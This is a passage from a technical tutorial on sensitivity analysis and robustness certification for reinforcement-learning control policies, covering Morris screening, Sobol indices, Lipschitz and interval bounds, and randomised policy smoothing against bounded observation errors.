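Corners in a function are less harmful than jumps, but they can still make some methods inaccurate. One fast alternative, the complex-step method, adds a tiny imaginary number to a parameter and calculates the derivative from the imaginary part of the result. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a pendulum balanced on a motorised cart. Without a controller, the method agreed closely with automatic differentiation and took as little as a fifth of the time. Its errors were much larger when a neural network controlled the cart. The complex-step method requires a smooth function,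 but the network used ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input and so have a corner at zero.

The third option is a *likelihood-ratio derivative*. It leaves the simulated episodes as they are and asks how much likelier or less likely a change in the parameter would make each one:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[G\sum_t \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

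This form applies when the parameter affects only the transitions. The policy's probabilities drop out because a fixed policy does not depend on $\theta$. The formula does not differentiate the policy, so the policy can have thresholds. But the analyst needs a formula for the transition probabilities, which many simulators do not provide, and the parameter must not change which next states are possible. The backlog example violates the second condition. The backlog has probability density 1 everywhere between $\theta$ and $\theta+1$, so the derivative of the log density is zero and the estimate is again 0 instead of 1. If $\omega$ were normally distributed, the estimate would be correct.

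Likelihood-ratio derivatives can also be very noisy. If $\theta$ shifts the next state, and the random part of that state has a standard deviation of 0.01, each term of the sum has a standard deviation of 100. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the sum is about 3,200, before multiplication by the return. Subtracting the average return from $G$ and pairing each reward only with the transitions before it reduce this noise but do not eliminate it.

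Derivatives for different parameters have different units, so the analyst must rescale them before ranking. Xu and Tran multiply each derivative by the parameter's nominal value to compare the effects of equal percentage changes. If one parameter might be off by 50% and another by 1%, multiplying each derivative by its parameter's plausible error is more useful.

### A small derivative near a catastrophic failure

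A short example shows how badly a derivative can mislead at some distance from the context where the analyst computed it. Suppose a state follows

$$x_{t+1}=(a-k)\,x_t,$$

where $a$ belongs to the environment and $k$ is the strength of the policy's correction. An engineer tunes the policy in an environment with $a=1.2$ and settles on $k=1$. The cost is the sum of the squared states from $x_0=1$. As long as $|a-k|<1$, this is a geometric series:

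$$C(a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(a-k)^{2t}=\frac{1}{1-(a-k)^2},\qquad C'(a)=\frac{2(a-k)}{\bigl(1-(a-k)^2\bigr)^2}.$$

At $a=1.2$ the cost is about 1.04 and the derivative about 0.43. Extending the tangent line from there gives these predictions:

| Value of $a$ | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 1.9 | 1.35 | 5.26 |
| 1.99 | 1.38 | 50.3 |
| 2 | 1.39 | infinite |

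At $a=2$ the state stays at 1 forever, so every further step adds 1 to the cost. Including the second derivative raises the prediction there only to 2.20, and no polynomial can predict an infinite value. If the engineer had used the same policy at $a=1$, the derivative would have been zero, and the policy would still have failed at $a=2$. The distance to failure depends on where $|a-k|$ reaches 1, which cannot be determined from the slope. In larger systems this distance can be very small, and some optimal controllers have no guaranteed margin.

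Simulation can also hide the boundary. If every episode stops after 100 steps, the measured cost is about 43 at $a=1.99$ and 100 at $a=2$. Both costs are finite, so they don't show that the system settles down at $a=1.99$ but not at $a=2$. The analyst should therefore run the policy across the whole plausible range of $a$ and check whether the cost keeps rising with longer episodes. The same caution applies to the derivative of a worst-case cost with respect to the radius, because that derivative describes the cost only for small radii.

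### Screening many parameters with the Morris method

The method that Max Morris published in 1991 measures the effect of each parameter at several places in the parameter space, and costs little enough for simulators with many parameters. It works as follows:

1. Rescale each parameter so that its plausible range runs from 0 to 1, and allow a few evenly spaced values, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Pick a random starting point on this grid and run the policy there.
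3. Change one parameter by a fixed step $\Delta$, up or down (2/3 is the usual step with four values), and run the policy again.
4. Leave that parameter at its new value, change the next one, and continue until every parameter has changed once.
5. Repeat from $r$ random starting points, usually between 4 and 15.

Each change of parameter $i$ gives an *elementary effect*, which for an upward step is

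$$E_i=\frac{J(\theta+\Delta e_i)-J(\theta)}{\Delta}.$$

The mean absolute effect $\mu_i^*$ and the spread $\sigma_i$ summarise the $r$ effects of each parameter:

$$\mu_i^*=\frac1r\sum_{j=1}^r|E_i^{(j)}|,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{r-1}\sum_{j=1}^r\bigl(E_i^{(j)}-\bar E_i\bigr)^2}.$$

If $\mu_i^*$ and $\sigma_i$ are both close to zero, the parameter probably doesn't matter within its range. A large $\mu_i^*$ with a small $\sigma_i$ means that the parameter has much the same effect everywhere. A large $\sigma_i$ means that its effect varies, either because it interacts with other parameters or because its own effect is nonlinear, and the method doesn't distinguish between these causes. The mean $\mu_i^*$ uses absolute values because the effects of a parameter that helps in half of the contexts and harms in the other half could otherwise cancel out.

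The method needs $r(p+1)$ settings. With 20 parameters and ten starting points, that is 210, whereas testing every combination of minimum and maximum values would take more than a million.

Noise raises $\mu_i^*$ because absolute values turn random differences of either sign into positive ones. Suppose a single return has a standard deviation of 10 and the analyst averages 25 episodes per setting, with fresh seeds each time. With a step of 2/3, even a parameter that has no effect would have a $\mu_i^*$ of about 3.4. The analyst can easily measure this floor by adding a dummy parameter that the simulator ignores. Sharing seeds along each path lowers the floor, often a great deal.

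Many tests of learned policies still vary one parameter, or one group of parameters, from a single baseline. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) did this for a policy that receives a description of the aircraft it flies. The researchers changed the aircraft without updating the description. The policy tolerated errors in mass very well, and errors in the motors' response time up to a moderate level, but it was more sensitive to errors in the motors' positions and angles. These results help engineers decide what to measure before a flight, but they don't show whether an error in mass becomes dangerous when a motor's angle is also wrong.

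### Dividing the variance among the parameters

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, take such combinations into account. The analyst assigns a probability distribution to each parameter, treats the parameters as independent, and asks how much of the resulting variance in $J$ each one accounts for. The *first-order index* $S_i$ measures the effect of parameter $i$ by itself, and the *total index* $T_i$ adds all its interactions:

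$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[J\mid\theta_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)},\qquad T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(J\mid\theta_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}.$$

The symbol $\theta_{\sim i}$ means every parameter except $i$. $S_i$ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew the value of parameter $i$. $T_i$ is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all the other parameters.

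Suppose $f=x_1+2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Then $f$ has mean 0 and variance $1+4=5$. Given $x_1$, the average of $f$ is $x_1$, which has variance 1, so $S_1=1/5=0.2$. Given $x_2$, the average is always 0, so $S_2=0$.

The total index for an input is the average variance it causes when the other input is fixed, divided by the total variance, which is 5 here. If $x_2=1$, then $f=3x_1$, with variance 9. If $x_2=-1$, then $f=-x_1$, with variance 1. The average is 5, so $T_1=1$. For either value of $x_1$, the variance from $x_2$ is 4, so $T_2=0.8$. The second input has no effect on its own when averaged over $x_1$, but it contributes to 80% of the variance through its interaction with $x_1$. The total indices sum to more than 1 because both include this interaction.

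Now suppose the analyst instead starts from a baseline of zero and varies $x_2$ alone. With $x_1=0$, the function is zero whatever $x_2$ is, so the test shows no effect at all. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ at the baseline is also zero. An analyst who drops $x_2$ on this evidence will not discover that it reverses the effect of $x_1$. (The Morris method does detect $x_2$. Changing it between $-1$ and $+1$ always changes $f$ by 4 in size, and changing $x_1$ changes $f$ by 6 or 2, also 4 on average.)

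Interactions also appear in real tests. In about 20,000 simulated trials with a robot arm, *ROBOGATE* (2026) found that the success rate rose from below 10% on very slippery objects to above 70% on grippy ones, and fell from about 50% to about 20% as the objects became heavier. In a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of success, the strongest interaction was between friction and mass ($z=-10.00$). The paper interprets this as proof that a slippery, heavy object is worse than the separate effects predict. However, if the interaction term is the plain product of friction and mass, a negative coefficient means that friction helps less as mass increases, and that a slippery, heavy object does slightly better on the log-odds scale than the separate effects predict. The analyst should therefore look at the success rates for the combinations themselves as well as the size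 of the interaction.

### How many runs the indices need

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, describe a standard way to estimate both indices. The analyst draws two independent tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows of parameter values. For each parameter $i$, a further table $C_i$ copies $A$ but takes column $i$ from $B$. A row of $C_i$ thus differs from the same row of $A$ in only one parameter, and shares only that parameter with the row of $B$. The estimates are

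$$\hat T_i=\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_j\bigl(J(A_j)-J(C_{i,j})\bigr)^2}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(J)},\qquad \hat S_i=\frac{\frac1N\sum_j J(B_j)\bigl(J(C_{i,j})-J(A_j)\bigr)}{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(J)}.$$

This takes $N(p+2)$ evaluations. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026), a satellite design study, used $N=1000$ with 18 uncertain inputs, for a total of $1000\times(18+2)=20{,}000$ evaluations.

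A policy's average return costs more, because one episode gives only a noisy estimate of it. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) deals with the same problem in a random simulation of infection by averaging $K$ runs at every setting, so the cost becomes $KN(p+2)$. Too small a $K$ distorts the indices. Suppose the parameters cause a variance of 4 in the average return, and individual episodes have a variance of 100. Averaging 25 episodes leaves a noise variance of 4. With fresh seeds, a parameter that does nothing then appears to have a total index of

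$$\frac{0+4}{4+4}=0.5.$$

With 400 episodes per setting, the false index falls to about 0.06, but a study the size of the satellite example would need 8 million episodes. Using the same seeds for matching rows of $A$ and $C_i$ cancels much of the noise in the numerator. Screening first with the Morris method is also sensible, because Sobol indices are then needed only for the parameters that remain.

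### How the assumed ranges affect the indices

Sobol indices depend on both the policy and the distribution the analyst chose for the parameters. If $J=x_1+x_2$ and the inputs are independent with equal ranges, each input has an index of 0.5. Doubling the range of $x_1$ multiplies its variance by four, so the indices become 0.8 and 0.2, although neither the policy nor the environment has changed. In the control example above, the indices look normal if the range of $a$ stops at 1.5, but they do not exist if it extends to 2, because even the average cost is then infinite.

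*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) presents a way to check how much the total indices depend on this choice of distribution. The method reweights the existing results to estimate averages under a different distribution, so it needs no further simulation. It divides the parameter space into boxes, each containing at least 50 sampled points in the paper's examples. For each box, it then determines whether more probability there would raise or lower an index. Combining these shifts produces the distribution near the original one that changes the index most. Heavy weights on a few runs make the estimates unreliable, so Hart and Gremaud accept a shift only if it increases the relative sampling error by a factor of no more than 1.5.

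They tried this on the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere, with 10,000 samples. Three physical parameters varied by 3% either way and three starting values by 20%. Two of the physical parameters had the largest indices, but the values of those indices and the parameters' relative importance were uncertain. One starting value had an index near zero under every shift, so an analyst could safely leave it fixed. This is perhaps the most useful result in practice, because it shows which conclusions hold even when the distribution is guessed poorly.

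The check can give false reassurance. When Hart and Gremaud replaced the uniform distribution of that starting value with a lopsided one, the indices appeared robust because the automatic division into boxes had never split along this input. Every box therefore included values with very low probability, which allowed only tiny shifts. They had to refine the boxes by hand to permit larger shifts. More fundamentally, reweighting can only redistribute probability within the ranges that the analyst sampled. If no run had $a$ above 1.5, reweighting cannot reveal the failure at 2.

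Correlation between parameters also affects the total indices. Hart and Gremaud use the function $1.5x_1+1.25x_2+x_3$ to show that all three indices shrink as the inputs become more correlated, while their relative sizes stay the same. In that example the ranking doesn't change, but the individual percentages mean little. For independent parameters, their method for separate distributions alters each parameter's distribution without introducing correlations. They suggest starting with a wide interval for each parameter, with more probability near the best estimate, and then testing how the indices respond.

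Robot benchmarks involve the same choice, because they use a few parameter values to represent a kind of change. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests each event with two fixed sets of parameters. For each of its 14 trained policies, the success rates under the two sets differed by at least 12.2 points on at least one event, and for one policy the largest difference was 36.4 points. These figures are the largest of many differences, so they exaggerate the typical one, but a benchmark with only one set per event could easily have given a different picture of a policy's robustness.

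### Parameter rankings for learned policies

The cart experiments by Xu and Tran show that the ranking depends on the policy as well as on the physics. They trained one policy on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment and another on a simplified linear model that omitted the damping of the cart and the pendulum's hinge, and the inertia of the motor's shaft. Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation, and the second did so even on the detailed model. On the real cart, the first policy balanced the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees. The second failed in three of five runs and shook constantly in the other two.

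To look for the reason, Xu and Tran ran both policies on the detailed model and ranked its 12 parameters by a *derivative-based global sensitivity measure*. This is the average squared derivative over the whole parameter range:

$$\nu_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],\qquad T_i\le\frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

The inequality holds when the parameters are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the function has no jumps. Jumps are excluded because a policy that switches at a threshold can have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Under these conditions, a small $\nu_i$ guarantees a small total index, but the total index can be small even when $\nu_i$ is large. The table gives some of the ranks, with 1 the most influential.

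| Parameter | Policy trained on the simplified model | Policy trained on the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Motor's voltage constant | 2 | 5 |
| Motor's torque constant | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Damping of the cart | 5 | 9 |
| Length of the pendulum | 6 | 1 |
| Damping of the hinge | 12 | 11 |

The cart's damping, which the simplified model omitted, mattered more for the policy that failed. Xu and Tran suggest that omitting it may have been one of the main causes of the failure, while the other two omissions probably did little harm. This is plausible, but ranks alone don't show how large the effects were, and they compared only one policy of each type. The simplified model was also linear, which could have caused some of the failure. Training a third policy on the simplified model with only the damping restored would have tested the explanation directly.

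They also simulated 80,979 starting conditions on the detailed model. The policy trained on that model stabilised 57% of them, and the other policy stabilised only 20%. They had concentrated the sample around earlier successes, so these figures can be used to compare the two policies but not to estimate how often either would succeed from a random start.

In a follow-up study, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) used a sensitivity ranking to decide which parameters to vary while training a policy to swing the pendulum up from its hanging position. They sampled 10,000 parameter settings and chose three motor parameters with low to moderate influence. During training, these three varied randomly by up to 5% between episodes. Under the strongest simulated disturbance, the resulting policy brought the pendulum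 near upright in 100 of 100 episodes. Two other policies, one trained with four parameters varying by up to 10% and one with all parameters varying by up to 10%, each did so in 88. Of the policies they tried on the real cart, only the one trained with three varying parameters worked.

This success is weak evidence for the ranking. The four-parameter version also had twice the variation and a longer training schedule, so the extra parameter may not have caused its failure. The assumed uncertainties were also very unequal. Masses and the pendulum's length varied by 1%, gravity by less than 1% either way, and everything else by 50%. With rescaled inputs, raising a parameter's uncertainty from 1% to 50% multiplies its squared derivative by 2,500.

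They also ranked the parameters of the uncontrolled system, with no voltage applied to the motor. The torque constant determines how strongly the cart responds to a voltage, so it loses most of its importance when there is no voltage. In the 2025 study, the torque constant and the voltage constant were among the five most influential parameters when a policy controlled the cart. Those policies balanced the pendulum rather than swinging it up, so the rankings are not directly comparable. Even so, an analyst who wants to know which parameters affect a policy should run the analysis with that policy in control.

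Sobol indices can also help to study how training depends on uncertain inputs. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues did this in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) for policies that choose the conditions of a chemical reaction one at a time. They trained 50 policies, each with a reward model fitted to a different 30% of the available reactions, and tested their analysis on 100 more. Since retraining thousands of policies would be impractical, they fitted a polynomial to the 50 and computed the indices from its coefficients. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the two terms of $x_1+2x_1x_2$ contribute the squares of their coefficients, 1 and 4, to the total variance of 5.

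The choice of catalyst varied least between the policies, with a total variance of about 71, and the choice of additive varied most, at about 179. The researchers conclude that a chemist can trust the recommended catalyst more than the recommended additive. But there were 24 additives and only 4 catalysts, so if the total sums the variance of every option, part of the gap may reflect the number of options. The polynomial was also less reliable for additives, where its 95% intervals contained the true values only 77% of the time. Since every policy came from a different training run, the analysis does not measure how one finished policy would respond to a new environment.

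### Variance and harm

A parameter can account for most of the variance in a policy's return without causing any serious failures. Suppose the first of two independent parameters raises or lowers a return of 100 by 10 points, with equal probability. The second does nothing in 99.5% of contexts and lowers the return by 100 in the rest. The first contributes a variance of 100 and the second about 50, so their Sobol indices are 0.67 and 0.33. Yet the second parameter causes all the serious failures. Variance also counts improvements in the same way as losses.

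One remedy is to compute the indices for whether the return falls below 50, instead of for the return itself. The first parameter then gets an index of 0 and the second an index of 1. But failures are so rare that 1,000 random settings would contain only about five, so the estimate needs a far larger sample or one drawn more heavily from the dangerous region.

Another approach works backward from outcomes to parameters. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, records the scene parameters and outcome of each episode, then trains a neural network to estimate which parameter values are likely given a success or a failure. If failures cluster where the camera is far from its usual position, for instance, the estimated distribution shows how far it must move before they become common, which a single index cannot show. The estimate depends on the distribution of test scenes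 as much as an index does, because a dangerous value that is rare in the tests will also be rare among the failures.

When the main concern is the worst combination of parameter values, the analyst can test the extremes directly. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested vibration controllers at all $2^8=256$ combinations of the minimum and maximum values of eight quantities, six of them physical parameters. With five trained policies per learning method, this took 1,280 simulations for each method. A comparison controller that relied only on a model of the powertrain sometimes beat the proposed learned one, but its performance deteriorated severely on other versions of the powertrain, which an average could easily have hidden. The number of combinations doubles with every added parameter, so 18 parameters would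 need 262,144. Testing the extremes will also miss a worst value that lies inside a range, as when a machine vibrates most at an intermediate speed.

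## Bounding the effect of altered observations

Bounds also cover changes that nobody tested. Errors in what the policy observes are a good place to start, because they don't change how the world itself behaves. For example, a camera may be slightly out of focus, or a monitor may report 41 waiting jobs when there are 40.

### Budgets for observation errors

In state $s_t$, the policy receives the correct observation $o(s_t)$ plus an error $\delta_t$:

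$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid o(s_t)+\delta_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=R(s_t,a_t).$$

The next state and the reward depend on the true state and the action, so an error in the observation can do harm only by changing the action. But one changed action can send the system into states it would otherwise have avoided, and the harm may appear much later.

Researchers usually call the radius for such errors a *budget*. It limits their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared components, either at each step or over a whole episode of $H$ steps:

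$$\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2+\dots+\|\delta_H\|^2}\le B.$$

Over $H$ steps, errors within a per-step budget $\varepsilon$ have a total Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. A budget of 0.05 per step over 100 steps therefore stays within an episode budget of 0.5. Over the same 100 steps, an episode budget of 0.05 allows 0.005 per step if the errors are equal, but it also allows a single error of 0.05 at the most harmful step. In Pong, a video game similar to table tennis, an error matters far more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is moving away. A per-step budget suits constant errors, such as those from a miscalibrated sensor, and an episode budget suits occasional glitches.

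The analyst should rescale the observation's features before setting either budget. Otherwise, calculating an error's length means adding squared metres to squared degrees, and the choice of units determines which errors count as small.

### What attacks and certificates establish

An *attack* is a search for errors within the budget that do as much damage as possible. Whatever errors it finds are allowed changes, so the worst case is at least that bad. A certificate limits the worst case from the other side:

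$$\text{certified return}\;\le\;\text{worst-case return}\;\le\;\text{attacked return}.$$

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) built an attack for episode budgets. At each step, the attack uses the network's gradient to look for a small error in the observation that makes the policy choose a much worse action. If it finds no action that is bad enough, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves the budget for later steps. They ran the attack with several definitions of "bad enough" and reported the most damaging result for each budget.

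Suppose that a policy succeeds in 85% of attacked episodes and has a certified lower bound of 78%. The policy passes if the operator requires 75% and fails if the operator requires 90%. If the operator requires 80%, we can't tell whether the policy passes without a stronger attack or a tighter certificate. The gap alone doesn't show whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose. Both numbers must refer to the same policy and the same kind of budget, and each has sampling error.

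### Lipschitz constants

A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the length of the change in its input. Many policies give every action a score and choose the highest. If the best action leads the runner-up by $g$ and every score has Lipschitz constant $L$, an error of length $\varepsilon$ lowers the best score by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raises the other by at most $L\varepsilon$. The choice is therefore safe from any error shorter than

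$$\frac{g}{2L}.$$

A valid constant for a neural network is the product of the largest factors by which its layers can stretch a change. Three layers that each stretch a change by a factor of at most 5 give $L=125$, even if no change is stretched by the full factor in all three. With a lead of 2, the certified radius is then only 0.008.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, avoid this product by averaging each score over Gaussian noise in the observation. If the original scores lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged scores have the Lipschitz constant

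$$L=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac2\pi},$$

whatever the network's weights. With scores between 0 and 10 and $\sigma=0.1$, this is about 80, so a lead of 2 gives a radius of about 0.0125. They also prove a sharper result. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two highest averaged scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The action cannot change within the radius

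$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(u_1)-\Phi^{-1}(u_2)\right).$$

For scores of 6 and 4 this is about 0.025, twice the first figure. More noise makes the averaged scores change more slowly, but it also narrows the best action's lead, so a moderate amount usually works best. The range of a network's scores is rarely known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from a sample of states and clipped the scores to that range. The certificate therefore applies to the clipped network.

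### Propagating intervals through the network

Another approach is to replace the observation with an interval that contains all its possible values, and to calculate the interval of possible outputs for each layer in turn. Suppose a network receives one number $x$, whose correct value is 1, and computes

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\quad h_2=\max(0,2x-1),\quad \text{score}_A=3h_1-h_2,\quad \text{score}_B=h_2+0.6.$$

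At $x=1$, A scores 2 and B scores 1.6, so the policy chooses A. If the error is at most 0.05, $h_1$ lies between 0.95 and 1.05 and $h_2$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Score A is then at least $3(0.95)-1.1=1.75$ and score B at most $1.1+0.6=1.7$. These bounds certify that the policy still chooses A for every error up to 0.05.

With an error of up to 0.1, the same calculation gives at least 1.5 for A and at most 1.8 for B, so it cannot certify the choice of A. The policy would still choose A until $x$ reached 1.4. The bounds are loose because the calculation combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although both depend on the same $x$ and cannot take these values together. It certifies only errors of up to about 0.057, a seventh of the true radius of 0.4. Better versions express each unit as a linear function of the input, or bound it by two such functions. That recovers the full 0.4 here because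 both units stay above zero. In deep networks, where many units may switch between zero and positive values, some looseness remains.

An early method of this kind, CARRL, chooses the action with the best guaranteed score. Wu and colleagues consider it suitable only for observations with few dimensions. Kumar and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the return, which may differ from the actual return.

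Interval bounds, like Lipschitz bounds on the scores, certify one action at one observation. If no action in an episode can change, the return cannot change. But if the certificate fails at even one step, the analyst can conclude nothing about the return without exploring what happens after the other action. Certificates for unchanged actions are also useless when the action is continuous, such as acceleration, because almost any error changes it a little.

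### Randomised smoothing of a whole episode

The method of Kumar and colleagues, *policy smoothing*, certifies the return directly and lets individual actions change. It adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every component of every observation before the policy receives it. The analyst runs this noisy policy without any other errors and measures its probability of success, $p$. For any errors with a total length of at most $B$, the probability of success is then at least

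$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

Take $p=0.9$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $B=0.05$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $B/\sigma=0.5$, the certified probability is

$$\Phi(1.28-0.5)=\Phi(0.78)\approx0.78.$$

Suppose that, in a one-step game, the policy succeeds whenever a single noisy reading is less than 0.128 above the correct value. This limit is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.9. An error that raises the reading by 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.078, or 0.78 standard deviations, and the success probability falls to 0.78. The bound is therefore exact for this game, and no formula that uses only $p$, $B$ and $\sigma$ can improve on it. In a real task, the worst case may be much milder.

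The result depends heavily on how the analyst states the budget. If each of 100 steps can have an error of 0.05, the total Euclidean length is 0.5, or five standard deviations, and the certified probability is about 0.0001.

The analyst doesn't know $p$ exactly and must use a lower confidence limit instead. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 episodes, the limit is about 0.895 at 95% confidence, which lowers the certificate to 0.77. With 90 successes in 100 episodes, the limit is about 0.84 and the certificate is just under 0.7.

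The certificate also applies only to the policy with the noise, so the operator has to keep adding noise in actual use. This normally reduces performance somewhat. In the invented figures of the next table, doubling the noise lowers the success rate without errors from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Episode budget $B$ | Certified success, $\sigma=0.1$ | Certified success, $\sigma=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
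| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The policy with less noise has the better certificate for small budgets but the worse one for large budgets, so an analyst should decide on the budget before choosing the noise level.

### Errors that depend on earlier steps

Smoothing was already an established method for single predictions, such as classifying an image, where an error shifts the centre of the Gaussian noise without changing its shape. The proof relies on this. But in an episode, the error at one step can depend on what happened before. Suppose an attacker pushes the second reading upwards only after inferring from the first action that noise pushed the first reading upwards. The second reading then depends on the noise in the first, and the two together no longer follow a Gaussian distribution with a shifted centre. Ordinary faults can also depend on earlier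 steps. For example, a sensor that overheats under heavy use makes larger errors after some actions than after others.

The formula holds only if no strategy of this kind does more damage than the worst fixed error of length $B$. Kumar and colleagues prove in four steps that none does.

1. An attacker gains nothing by choosing errors at random. After any given history, at least one of the possible choices is as damaging as the average of them, so the attacker can always make that choice.
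2. In the worst case the attacker uses the entire budget. If some of it is left at the last step, lengthening the last error makes the bound no better for the policy.
3. Consider the last two steps at which the attacker makes errors, and fix everything that happened before them. The remaining budget is then also fixed, at $\sqrt{B^2-U^2}$, where $U$ is the length already used. The noise in these two steps is Gaussian and equally wide in every direction, so the worst-case probability depends only on the combined length of the two errors. A single error of that length at the earlier step gives the same bound.
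4. Repeating this merger from the end of the episode to the beginning leaves one error of length $B$ at the first step. Since nothing precedes it, the formula for a single prediction applies.

The argument requires that the noise be independent at every step and that the attacker choose each step's error before knowing that step's noise. It places no conditions on the policy or the environment, so it also covers environments where the policy observes only part of the state. Many policies use several recent observations at once. For these, Kumar and colleagues let an error enter each observation only once, when it first arrives, and the error stays for as long as the policy uses that observation.

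### From success to the average return

The same formula also bounds the average return, because it applies to the probability that the return reaches any chosen threshold. Suppose the return is 0, 1 or 2, with a 90% chance of at least 1 and a 50% chance of 2. The average is $0.9+0.5=1.4$. If the observations are altered with $B/\sigma=0.5$, the two probabilities are still at least 0.78 and 0.31, so the average is at least 1.09.

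Kumar and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each certificate. In Cartpole, the policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill. The other two were Freeway, a video game about crossing a road, and a version of Pong that ends after one goal. In Cartpole and the short Pong game, the certified returns of the smoothed policies were higher than the returns of ordinary policies under attack. This is good evidence that smoothing helped, but it does not show how tight the certificates are, because the comparison is between different policies.

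Under attack, the smoothed policies earned returns far above the certificates, which could mean that the certificates were loose or that the attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because it targeted the policy's average response to 128 draws of noise, whereas the policy acts on a single draw.

In a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side scores 21 goals, the certificates gave no useful guarantee. The formula allows for environments where one early error ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong depends only slightly on the last. Errors that do the same damage in each of 25 similar rounds need five times the total length of those for one round, because total length is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. The noise the policy can tolerate, however, does not grow with the number of rounds. A single certificate for the whole episode is therefore a poor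 fit for long tasks made of nearly independent parts.

### Per-step budgets and a search over episodes

*CROP* appeared in June 2021, the same month as policy smoothing, and uses per-step budgets. Its radius for a single action is the one given above. For returns, Wu and colleagues give two bounds based on noise in every observation and a third based on a search.

The first bound treats the average return as a function of the whole sequence of errors and derives its Lipschitz constant in the same way as for the averaged scores. For a success probability of 0.9 and errors with a total length of half a standard deviation of the noise, it certifies only $0.9-0.8\times0.5=0.5$, compared with 0.78 from policy smoothing. The second bound applies to percentiles. For errors of the same total length, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the returns without attack, since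 $\Phi(0-0.5)\approx0.31$. Its formula matches that of Kumar and colleagues for an episode budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, so their proof extends it to errors that depend on earlier steps.

The search works only in deterministic environments. At each state, it uses the certified radii to list every action that an error within the budget could cause. It then follows each action and takes the lowest return it reaches. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, there are about a million action sequences, although pruning and reusing stored results can reduce the work.

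Wu and colleagues applied these methods to policies from nine training methods, on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a simulated motorway. For the more robust policies, the return certified by the search often equalled the return under their attack over a wide range of budgets, so the worst case is known at the budgets where the two match. Some policies had the same return under attack but very different certificates, so an attack alone would not have distinguished them.

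The results varied a lot between tasks. On Freeway, policies tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, and RadialRL, a method that trains against worst-case errors, gave the best certificates. On Pong, suitable noise levels were between 0.01 and 0.03, and the search certified a return above zero only for small budgets. The certified radius of single actions in Pong rose and fell periodically as play went back and forth, which could help an engineer find the moments when a more accurate observation is worth obtaining.

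### Bounding the average return directly

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with an optimisation problem. Errors change the probabilities of whole episodes, but the Gaussian noise limits the distance between the distributions with and without errors. The certificate is the lowest average return of any distribution within that distance. A convex program finds it from 1,000 simulated episodes, and 10,000 further episodes provide an estimate with 99% confidence.

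The version based on total variation is easy to work through by hand. Errors with a total length of $\varepsilon$ can produce a total variation distance of at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

For $\varepsilon/\sigma=0.5$ this is about 0.20. At worst, 20% of the probability moves from success to failure, so a success rate of 0.9 falls to 0.70. (The formula in *ReCePS* is $2\Phi(\varepsilon/(2\sigma^2)-1)$, which gives a distance of 0.32 even when there is no error. This looks like a misprint, and anyone who uses the method should take the version above.)

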